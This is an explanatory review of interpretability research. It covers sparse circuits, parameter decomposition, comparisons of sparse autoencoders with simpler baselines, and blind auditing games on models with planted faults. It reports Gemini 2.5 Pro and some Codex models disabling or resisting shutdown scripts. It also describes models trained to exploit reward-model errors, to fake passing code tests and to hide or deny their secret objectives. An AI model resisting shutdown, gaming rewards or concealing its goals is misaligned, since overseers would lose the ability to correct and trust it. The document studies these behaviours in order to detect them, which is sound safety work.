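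For example, suppose the opening mark has an attention score of 5 and nine other tokens have scores of 0. The head's softmax turns each score s into eˢ and divides by the total, so the opening mark gets 148/(148 + 9), or 94% of the attention. If the kind signal is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 0.94 after a double mark and −0.94 after a single one.

The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit, so Gao and colleagues are hopeful that someone could understand it without knowing the task in advance. But some of its parts also respond to other things in the training data.

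Another circuit provided a better test because Gao and colleagues could use it to predict a mistake. To close a list, the model must write one bracket, or two if the list is inside another list. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages the detector's signal over the text so far. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The researchers therefore expected the model to write too few brackets at the end of a long nested list, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

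### Doubts about the sparse circuits

Gao and colleagues say that their circuits are "not fully faithful" by the standard of causal scrubbing. On some tasks, but not all, they could swap activations that their explanation treated as equivalent. It was also much harder to replace the activations of supposedly irrelevant parts with random ones than with their averages. They argue that averaging is still reasonable evidence, because pushing a model into an unusual state should hurt its performance much more often than help it.

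*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Jacob Drori, February 2026) reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect how the model does the tasks. This worry is plausible because the search procedure rewards any small set of parts that can do the task, whether or not the full model uses them in that way.

The tidy circuits are also not typical of the models that contain them. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed nonzero MLP weights one at a time, had an AI write a short rule for when each weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. A rule held up reliably for about 15% of these weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models and for 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary model trained on the same stories. Sparse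 training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short explanation. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Better software could reduce the difference, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

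They therefore want to use sparse models to study ordinary ones through *bridges*, which translate activations between the two at each layer. In a preliminary test, they gave both models text that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal to the value for a single quotation mark, translated the change, and added it to the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

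### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

*Parameter decomposition* works on an existing model. It splits the weights into parts and looks for a split in which each input needs only a few of them. Take a layer that doubles its first input and triples its second:

| Original weights | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 3) | (0, 0) | (0, 3) |

The two parts add up to the original. On the input (1, 0), the second part contributes nothing, so an explanation of the output can ignore it. In a real network, the right split is not obvious, and because of superposition a matrix may contain more useful parts than it has rows or columns.

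The attribution-based version, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), used parts that were each as large as the whole network. For every input, it estimated which parts had the most influence and trained those to reproduce the output alone. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation needed by using much smaller parts, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction. A second network learns to predict which parts each input needs, and training tests these predictions by weakening the remaining parts by random amounts.

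Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added an adversary that searches for the most damaging way to weaken the pieces. Their method minimises

L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_random + β₃L_few + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_remainder

The first two terms measure how much the output changes when pieces are weakened adversarially and at random. If the second network gives a piece an importance of 0.2 on some input, the adversary can scale that piece by anything from 0.2 to 1. The third term penalises using many pieces on one input, and the fourth penalises pieces that are needed on many inputs, which makes it less likely that one piece combines several functions. The last term penalises any difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights. The β values set the balance between the terms.

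The adversary is meant to rule out false explanations. If one piece adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a lenient test would count both as unimportant. But removing only one changes the score by 5. More extremely, researchers could invent a separate piece for each training example that gives the right output for that example alone. These pieces would reproduce the training data perfectly but explain nothing about the network. The explanation would fail if the adversary left some of the supposedly unneeded pieces switched on.

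Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the tables that convert tokens to activations and back. They found about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model uses an average of 205 per token. When they randomly weakened pieces, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, which the original model had reached after 27% of its training. When they kept only the pieces rated as important, the loss was higher still, matching the original model after 8% to 12% of its training.

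The adversary did much more damage the longer it searched. In the table, 0 would mean that the predictions hadn't changed.

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the original model were certain of the next word, a divergence of 0.83 would mean the altered model gave that word a probability of 44%, and a divergence of 3.84 would mean a probability of 2%. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can therefore change the model's behaviour completely. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good explanation has to survive every such search, since an adversary can exploit tiny effects that would never add up in normal use. But they expect much greater robustness is possible. They also say their account is incomplete, because their attribution graphs show how strongly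 one piece influences another but not the function that connects them.

### Larger models, but only in part

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, this four-layer model was still the largest that anyone had fully decomposed. The paper's method uses fewer resources because it decomposes only the parts of a model that handle chosen inputs and leaves everything else in one large remainder.

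In a 12-layer model, they targeted two common lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers complete with "np" and "pd", and found 248 pieces. When they swapped the output directions of two pairs of pieces, the model completed each line with the other's abbreviation, while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The pieces had not been trained to work under this swap, so the result is good evidence that the researchers had found where the model stores the two completions. But Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that short memorised phrases are easy targets.

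In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) scaled to models with up to 8 billion parameters by decomposing only one weight matrix in each. They trained the pieces to reproduce that matrix's own output and tied each piece to a feature in the activations. In one test, an AI judge had to pick the odd one out of five texts, four of which activated the same piece while the fifth belonged to a different one. On a matrix from Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 62% of the time with their pieces, but only 20% of the time with pieces from Bushnaq and colleagues' method, which is no better than guessing.

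This gain in scale came with less rigour. Cao and colleagues left out the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects on their results. That requirement makes it possible to combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model.

### Ten parameters explained, 432 not

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple numerical tasks. One family finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a list of two, this just means finding the smaller number, and the network has two neurons and 10 parameters. ARC used its analysis of the trained network to write a perfect version by hand. It reads the numbers x₀ and x₁ in turn:

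after x₀: a = max(0, x₀), b = max(0, −x₀)

after x₁: a′ = max(0, −a + b + x₁), b′ = max(0, a − b − x₁)

scores: a′ − b′ for the first position, b′ − a′ for the second

For the list (3, 5), a is 3 and b is 0, and then a′ is 2 and b′ is 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position, which holds the smaller number. For (5, 3), the scores are −2 and 2. The method works for any two different numbers because a − b always equals x₀, so the last step subtracts one number from the other.

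The trained network does almost the same thing, but two of its coefficients that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048. From this difference, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate, without running the network on examples. Random testing would need tens of thousands of examples to estimate the rate equally well. ARC's practical standard for an explanation is that it must let someone estimate the network's accuracy from its structure at least as well as random testing does with the same amount of computation. ARC's wider theory is about estimating rare failures in the same way.

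For lists of three, ARC roughly met this standard on a network with 32 parameters. For lists of ten, the network has 16 neurons, 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3%. ARC worked out approximately what five of the neurons do. Several of them help compute the largest number in the list so far with one entry left out, which helps find the second-largest number. In the list 7, 9, 4, leaving out each number in turn gives maximums of 9, 7 and 9, and the smallest of these, 7, is the second-largest number. But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC couldn't untangle, and its approximations became less accurate for the more complex neurons. ARC could build a network by hand that uses these maximums and is right 99% of the time, but it couldn't show that the trained network works the same way, or predict the trained network's accuracy as well as random testing does.

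### Whether success would carry over

Gao's hope that fully explaining one model will make the next easier to explain depends on small models containing patterns that recur in large ones. The bracket mistake gives this some support, since an explanation of a sparse model predicted an error in ordinary ones. But the sparse and ordinary models had similar abilities, so the result is evidence that explanations carry over to a different kind of model, not to a larger one. The evidence from larger models is less encouraging. Wang and colleagues found that in GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, some of the heads that most directly affected the answer didn't attend to either name. Gao and colleagues also haven't managed to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

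ARC argues that researchers probably won't fully understand a network with billions of parameters until they can easily understand ones with a few hundred. A complete account of a large model would have to cover how it does tasks as simple as those the small networks do. However, a very small network may be unusually hard to interpret for its size. ARC's handmade solution for lists of ten uses 22 neurons, but the trained network has only 16, so it can't have a separate neuron for each step. Gao and colleagues found that making a sparse model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both its ability and its interpretability. A larger network can therefore be easier to interpret, although there is also far more to explain in the models people use.

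The behaviours that matter for safety are also much more complicated than closing a quotation. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on a forum post by leogao (2025), *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, asked how the method would scale to the circuits for a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues suggest building a bridged sparse model for one important area, such as deception or refusal, instead of for everything a model does. That would take far fewer resources, but it would explain the ordinary model only on the kinds of text researchers chose for training the bridge, and they would have to know in advance what deception by that model looks like.

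## Comparing interpretability methods with simpler ones

An interpretability method can describe a model correctly and still be less useful than a simpler method. Researchers test for this by comparing it with a *baseline*, a simple method that does the same job. In 2025, several groups ran such comparisons on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which the field had put a lot of work into, and the SAEs did worse than the baselines in most of them.

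### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results that helped persuade their team to give SAE research a lower priority. They tried to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to handle unfamiliar requests better than an ordinary linear probe, which uses every number in the activation and so has many chances to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

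They trained both kinds of probe on about 4,000 requests. Some of the harmful ones included *jailbreaks*, text meant to get a model to drop its safeguards. Some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The final test used datasets, jailbreaks and harmless variations that were all different from those in training. The researchers measured AUROC, which is how often a probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

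The ordinary probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features could, and they also did well on new requests of the same kind, but they did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. One cause is that SAEs lose information. An ordinary probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations did almost as well on familiar requests as one trained on the original activations, but its score fell by about 0.05 on unfamiliar ones.

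The result doesn't show what else went wrong. The SAE may have failed to learn the right features, or "harmful intent" may be a fuzzy judgement that no small set of features captures. In hindsight, Smith and colleagues were unsure whether even a perfect SAE should have beaten the linear probe.

### Probes on 113 datasets

A single task could suit SAEs badly, so in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They also made the tasks harder in ways they thought would favour SAEs, by using few examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, or test texts unlike the training texts.

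If researchers try enough SAE probes, some will beat the baseline by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues compared two hypothetical practitioners. Each picks the method that does best on one set of data and then uses it on another. The first can choose among five standard methods, and the second can also choose SAE probes. With plenty of data, the second practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse overall than the first. SAEs also gave no meaningful advantage when there were few examples or the classes were uneven. A standard linear probe did better than an SAE probe when labels were wrong or texts were unfamiliar.

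One failure involved a feature labeled "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. After the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC was 0.64, because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one biology dataset. Its researchers used each feature's highest activation in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried Anthropic's approach on 60 datasets, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. They then built a stronger baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, and the figure fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers' own account, says that this happened repeatedly and was discouraging "because we really wanted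 SAEs to win", so they were unlikely to have been biased against SAEs.

### Steering towards a concept

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested how well different methods make a model bring a chosen concept into its answers. They used two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and 500 concepts for each layer they studied. Another model graded every answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was

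score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Grades of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2, and a single 0 makes the score 0. A method therefore gets no credit if the model mentions the Golden Gate Bridge but doesn't answer the question.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well the methods detect a concept in a text. The table gives averages over both models.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
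|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | not applicable | 0.914 |

*Difference in means*, one of the simplest steering methods, takes the average activations on texts that contain a concept, subtracts the average on texts that don't, and uses the result as a direction. It beat SAEs at both tasks. A new method from Wu and colleagues, which learns a single direction from labelled examples, had a steering score of 0.543, so changing activations can work much better than the SAE results suggest.

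Poor feature labels explain much of the SAEs' failure at detection. When the researchers chose features using labelled examples, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words did almost as well, and the newly chosen features were no better for steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) partly reversed the steering result in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched SAE features in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and steered with the best matches. For several of the site's forums, the scores were close to LoRA's score in AxBench, although prompting was still better. The comparison with LoRA is loose, because LoRA's score came from different concepts and the simpler tags also improved the results for prompting. Because they steered with the best matches, the study shows what good SAE features can do, but not how often an SAE has a good feature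 for the concept a developer needs.

### Controls with random numbers

SAE researchers often score a feature by how well a language model can describe it and then use the description to predict when it is active. If this score reflects what a network has learned, it should be much lower for an untrained network.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on real language models with SAEs trained on versions of those models with random weights. The models came from Pythia, an open family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings the two kinds of SAE had similar automated interpretability scores, especially for the larger models. When the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of words, the scores fell to around chance.

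One possible explanation is that a random network partly preserves the structure already present in language. It still produces related activations whenever the word "bridge" appears, so an SAE can learn a feature for the word, and the description "the word 'bridge'" will be accurate. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they represent more abstract things. So SAEs may well find something that training put there, but the usual score doesn't show it. The test on which Tigges and colleagues' neuron descriptions reached 95% accuracy is similar and needs a similar control.

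In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used real language models but made parts of the SAE random. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. This SAE scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a normally trained one. It scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts without disturbing related ones.

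The directions could move by up to 37 degrees, though, which is not very close and leaves considerable room for learning in a space where random directions are almost perpendicular. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score was about 0.6. The editing test can therefore distinguish trained directions from random ones, though not very sharply.

A second experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four SAE designs found only 7–9% of the features, even though these SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth found 43%. All four found mainly the most common features. This would be a serious weakness in safety work, where the important feature might be active only on a few unusual inputs. Korznikov and colleagues use their results to criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs,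 and don't conclude that SAEs are useless.

### Finding things nobody was looking for

In the comparisons of probing and steering, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or steer. SAEs still help most when researchers don't know what to look for. Researchers can't collect labelled examples of a property they haven't thought of, but an SAE produces its list of features without any labels.

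For example, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. They then found that only the harmless requests included questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before making their main comparison, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's better result. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found that a punctuation feature could distinguish human writing from AI writing in one dataset, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space.

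Kantamneni and colleagues later showed that an ordinary probe could reveal the same flaw, though by then they knew what the flaw was. They ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Smith and colleagues think that with linear probes alone, they might never have noticed the question marks without reading through the data, but they also suspect that Kantamneni and colleagues' method would have worked.

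In another dataset, of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, an SAE feature for bad grammar often did not match the labels. When three language models checked 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote differed from the label 25% of the time. An ordinary probe also indicated these errors, but the single SAE feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, probably because the SAE was trained without the labels.

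Google DeepMind's team now considers SAEs a powerful tool for discovery. It credits them with showing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team recommends building a dataset for it rather than using SAEs.

### Choosing a proxy task

Beating a baseline matters only if the task is relevant to the real aim, so Google DeepMind's team derives each proxy task from a larger problem. If the problem is that models behave well only when they recognise a test, the proxy task could be to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested. Before settling on a task, the team asks whether success would convince them that they had made progress on the larger problem.

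The team's own SAE research in 2024 failed this check. The team measured progress by how accurately an SAE copied activations with a given number of active features. A perfect copy would have been excellent, but nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error would make possible. The team thinks it learned far more from tasks such as detecting harmful requests.

Even a sensible proxy can stop tracking the aim once researchers use it to choose between methods. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 lies, and in 95 of them the model writes that it is about to lie. The lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would catch those 95, while a detector that catches 80% of both admitted and unadmitted lies would catch 80. A developer who goes by the benchmark will choose the first detector, which would catch none of the lies told by a model that never writes that it is about to lie.

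The test-awareness task could drift too. The direction researchers subtracted from Claude's activations might represent fictional scenarios in general rather than tests specifically. Subtracting it might also have caused some of the bad behaviour that followed. The Google DeepMind team doubts this happened but considers it important to check.

### Why Gemini disabled a shutdown script

The team's investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much simple methods can achieve. The model sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, sometimes even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. This could look like a drive for self-preservation, and the team wanted to know whether it was, partly as practice for judging more worrying behaviour in later models.

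Studying the activations of a model as large as Gemini would have been expensive, so the researchers began with its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they changed the prompt to prioritize the shutdown, Gemini always complied, and they ended their investigation.

The effect of changing the prompt is stronger evidence than the model's written reasoning, which can be misleading. A strong drive to avoid shutdown should have caused at least some resistance after the clarification. A weaker preference that clear orders can override would also fit the result, but would be much less alarming.

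The explanation doesn't cover every model. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. The Google DeepMind team, which couldn't examine those models' internals, speculates that they may treat the script as another coding puzzle.

### Objections to judging methods by results

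Critics worry that this approach discards work that builds understanding. Unlike prompting, interpretability requires access to a model's activations and often requires training further networks to read them. If only projects that beat a prompt continue, the field will keep whatever improves the score, whether or not it explains anything. Natural language autoencoders might then fail on both usefulness and understanding, because their false claims make them risky as monitors and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of an explanation.

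One reply is that a proxy task can itself test understanding. Researchers can state what their explanation predicts and check whether it happens. Gao and colleagues did this when they used a circuit to predict that a model would write too few brackets at the end of long nested lists. Researchers can also plant a secret goal in a model and see whether colleagues can find it. Google DeepMind's team would welcome even a very complex method if it demonstrably worked. This reply answers the objection for research that already makes testable predictions, but it is a weaker answer for early work that may need years to produce them.

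Another objection is that the approach doesn't settle who should notice when a proxy has failed. The team tells researchers to look for flaws in their own proxies, try different data and review their progress regularly, ideally with someone outside the project. But it doesn't specify what result should make them abandon a proxy. New data will expose a failure only if it differs from the old data in the right way. Kantamneni and colleagues found the limits of the living-room feature because they thought of translating the sentences. To find the limits of the lie detector, somebody would need examples of lies without admissions and would have to know they were lies, and for a future system the first clear example might be a disaster.

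### What a lost comparison shows

Developers who want to detect or produce a known concept in a current model should try a prompt and a linear probe before they train an SAE. The evidence for this is good, with results from several groups and many tasks, but it is less clear what SAEs' losses to these simpler methods mean for SAEs in general. Smith and colleagues point out that a method can fail on a task that doesn't suit it or succeed on one chosen to favor it. They changed their priorities mainly because clear wins were rare across the field. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a list of a model's true features might give probes only a slight advantage.

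It also matters which methods outperformed the SAEs. A linear probe reads activations, so its success with harmful requests is still a success for white-box methods, though not for SAEs. But linear probes need labelled examples, which researchers may not have for a kind of deception they have never seen. Prompting did best at steering in AxBench, but developers train models to follow prompts, and a hostile system might not follow them. Reading Gemini's written reasoning worked because it included the source of the model's confusion.

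Christopher Potts, who worked on AxBench, makes a similar distinction in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In the near term, Potts would judge a model's risk mainly by having large teams of people and AIs try to provoke bad behaviour. Potts would also invest in interpretability for the long term, expecting those tests to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.

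The fact that SAEs do worse than a prompt or a labelled probe today is therefore weak evidence about how they would compare once prompts and labels stop working. But it gives no reason to expect SAEs to work then. The living-room feature failed when the language changed, even though nobody was trying to make it fail.

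## Blind tests on models with planted faults

Auditors who find nothing wrong with a new model can't tell whether it is sound or they missed something. In a blind test, researchers can check the auditors' findings against a fault planted in advance. One group, the *red team*, trains a model to have a hidden fault. Another, the *blue team*, tries to find the fault without knowing how the red team trained the model. Researchers call this an *auditing game* and the altered model a *model organism*, after the animals biologists use to study disease.

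### Anthropic's auditing game

Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a second AI that scores answers in place of a human judge. The chatbot may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game built around an extreme case of this. The game's red team invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. The team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents about these mistakes, then trained the model to exploit 47 of them and never admit why.

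The red team held back the other five mistakes from training to check that it had planted a general objective and not just 47 separate habits. The trained model also exploited mistakes it had only read about. The only link between putting chocolate in an omelette and avoiding advice to see a doctor is that, according to the documents, reward models score both highly.

Four blue teams investigated the model, with different levels of access to it and its training data. After a period of open investigation, they learned one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the team without it failed.

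The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the few training documents about reward models' mistakes. They could then read the full list of mistakes or ask the model what it knew about the subject. On the best team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the active features, and found one that responded most strongly to those documents.

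Anthropic's researchers found the documents just as easily by searching the training data for text similar to the same sentence, because the sentence and the documents are both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways. This weakened the initial impression that the SAE had extracted something the model was concealing. The three wins therefore depended mostly on access to the training data, and the fastest one didn't need the model's internals.

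A later analysis found stronger evidence that the SAE was useful. Searching the data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe turns up only more recipes. But the features active while the model wrote such a recipe included some for reward models' mistakes, and switching these on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. An internal method can thus link a behaviour to its cause even when the two have no words in common. However, the researchers already knew the cause, and Anthropic says the work doesn't settle whether interpretability helps in real audits.

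### Repeating the game with AI auditors

Four teams are too few to compare tools, and people can't play again once they know the answer. AI agents can repeat the game because they start each attempt with no memory of earlier ones. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. These scores may be somewhat inflated because the researchers also used this game to develop the agent.

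Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both important to the agent's success. But the SAE helped only when its own training data included the made-up documents, so it remained unclear whether an internal method could find the objective without them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this in 2026 with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words. They trained the NLA and an SAE on general text only and gave them to agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no knowledge of the original game. Without access to the training data, agents with the NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models.

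This is good evidence that an internal method can reveal a planted objective that the auditor has no documents about, although the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The NLA also had help that a real auditor might not have, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward models' biases. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned the individual behaviours but not the reward model. Someone looking for an unknown fault wouldn't know in advance which layer to use.

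The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the earlier rules undervalued. They checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand. The change is reasonable, but because the agent and the grading rules are both new, the 12–15% can't be compared with the earlier 13%.

Searching remained a strong method when the agents had the right data. Agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the made-up documents, found these documents almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. Agents with all the training data did worse because they expected the fault to come from later stages of training and mostly searched there.

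### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Testing a tool on a single model can't show how well it works on other faults. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that passes tests without solving the problem. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations and by training on documents describing it.

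Sheshadri and colleagues then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The weaker one taught them to imitate evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. The 14 behaviours and four combinations of training produced 56 models. For the models trained on documents, the stronger method reduced the confession rate from about 51% of test prompts to about 2%.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, nearly 12,000 investigations in all. In each investigation, it could chat with the model, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

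| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper AI writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's side of a chat, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with the helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
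| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

All of these except the steering are black-box methods. The agent also tried four other white-box tools: SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles, and steering with a direction meant to draw out confessions. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

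The white-box tools were least useful on the models that had learned best not to confess, even though interpretability is supposed to help most when a model withholds information. On models with conversation training and the stronger training against confession, no tool, white-box or black-box, raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

These averages hide some large gains. One planted behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. On the document-trained version with the weaker training against confession, the agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone, 8 with SAEs and 14 with activation oracles. Two of the black-box tools with a helper did slightly better, at 15.

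### When an agent can't use a good tool

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent, checking whether its output contained useful evidence. Some tools that did well on this check didn't help the agent, a difference they call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

The agent often barely used the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without a helper, the agent never tried it. A helper that automatically wrote and ran the prompts removed much of this problem, which explains most of the difference between 35% and 58%.

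Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. When it read Petri's reports, it questioned the model only about a third as often as with chat alone.

Even relevant evidence didn't always lead the agent to the right hypothesis. In a model that passed coding tests with faked solutions, SAEs found a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked for faked solutions.

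A tool's score in such a benchmark therefore depends partly on the agent. An agent more capable than Haiku 4.5 might get more from the same SAE. But developers who rely on automated audits need the agent and the tool to work together, so testing a tool alone can make it look more useful than it is.

Simpler experiments give a tool's output directly to an AI, which has to guess the model's secret. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret but deny knowing it. The secret was a word to give hints about, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. When asked directly, the models usually refused to say. Starting the model's answer with words such as "My secret is" revealed the instruction or the gender more than 90% of the time. The logit lens and SAEs also helped, but less. One reason is that a model can refuse without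 using its secret, so the activations may contain little trace of the secret.

*Pando* (2026) addresses the possibility that a black-box method may win such comparisons only because the model outputs explanations of its own decisions. Its 720 models make decisions using hidden rules and output true explanations, false ones or none. When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as every white-box method. Most of the white-box methods failed to improve predictions.

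### Whether planted faults are easier to find

Training a model on one narrow subject can leave obvious traces in its activations. Cywiński and colleagues saw this in an earlier version of their experiment, where white-box methods were unrealistically good at finding the secret word. This advantage disappeared after they retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated conversation as secret-related material.

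Natural behaviours may not leave such traces. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in models' responses to real users' prompts, then edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave the range of a random-number function as 2 to 9, when it was actually 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

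The researchers then gave another agent the original conversation and asked it whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs did not improve its predictions over reading the conversation alone. This held for both models they studied and with predictors from three companies.

Karvonen and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to what the auditor has to find. In a model with a planted fault, an auditor can look for a concept that is out of place, such as reward models in a recipe. In the Gemma example, the cause is already in the prompt, and the auditor needs to know which part of it produced the mistake. The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour but not the link between them. The link was explicit in NLA explanations for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

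This result is a reason not to assume that success in an auditing game carries over to ordinary faults. It does not show that the tools would miss a concealed motive, because most of the behaviours were odd mistakes that nobody had trained the model to hide. The agent also wasn't allowed to change activations, since that would come close to running the experiment it had to predict.

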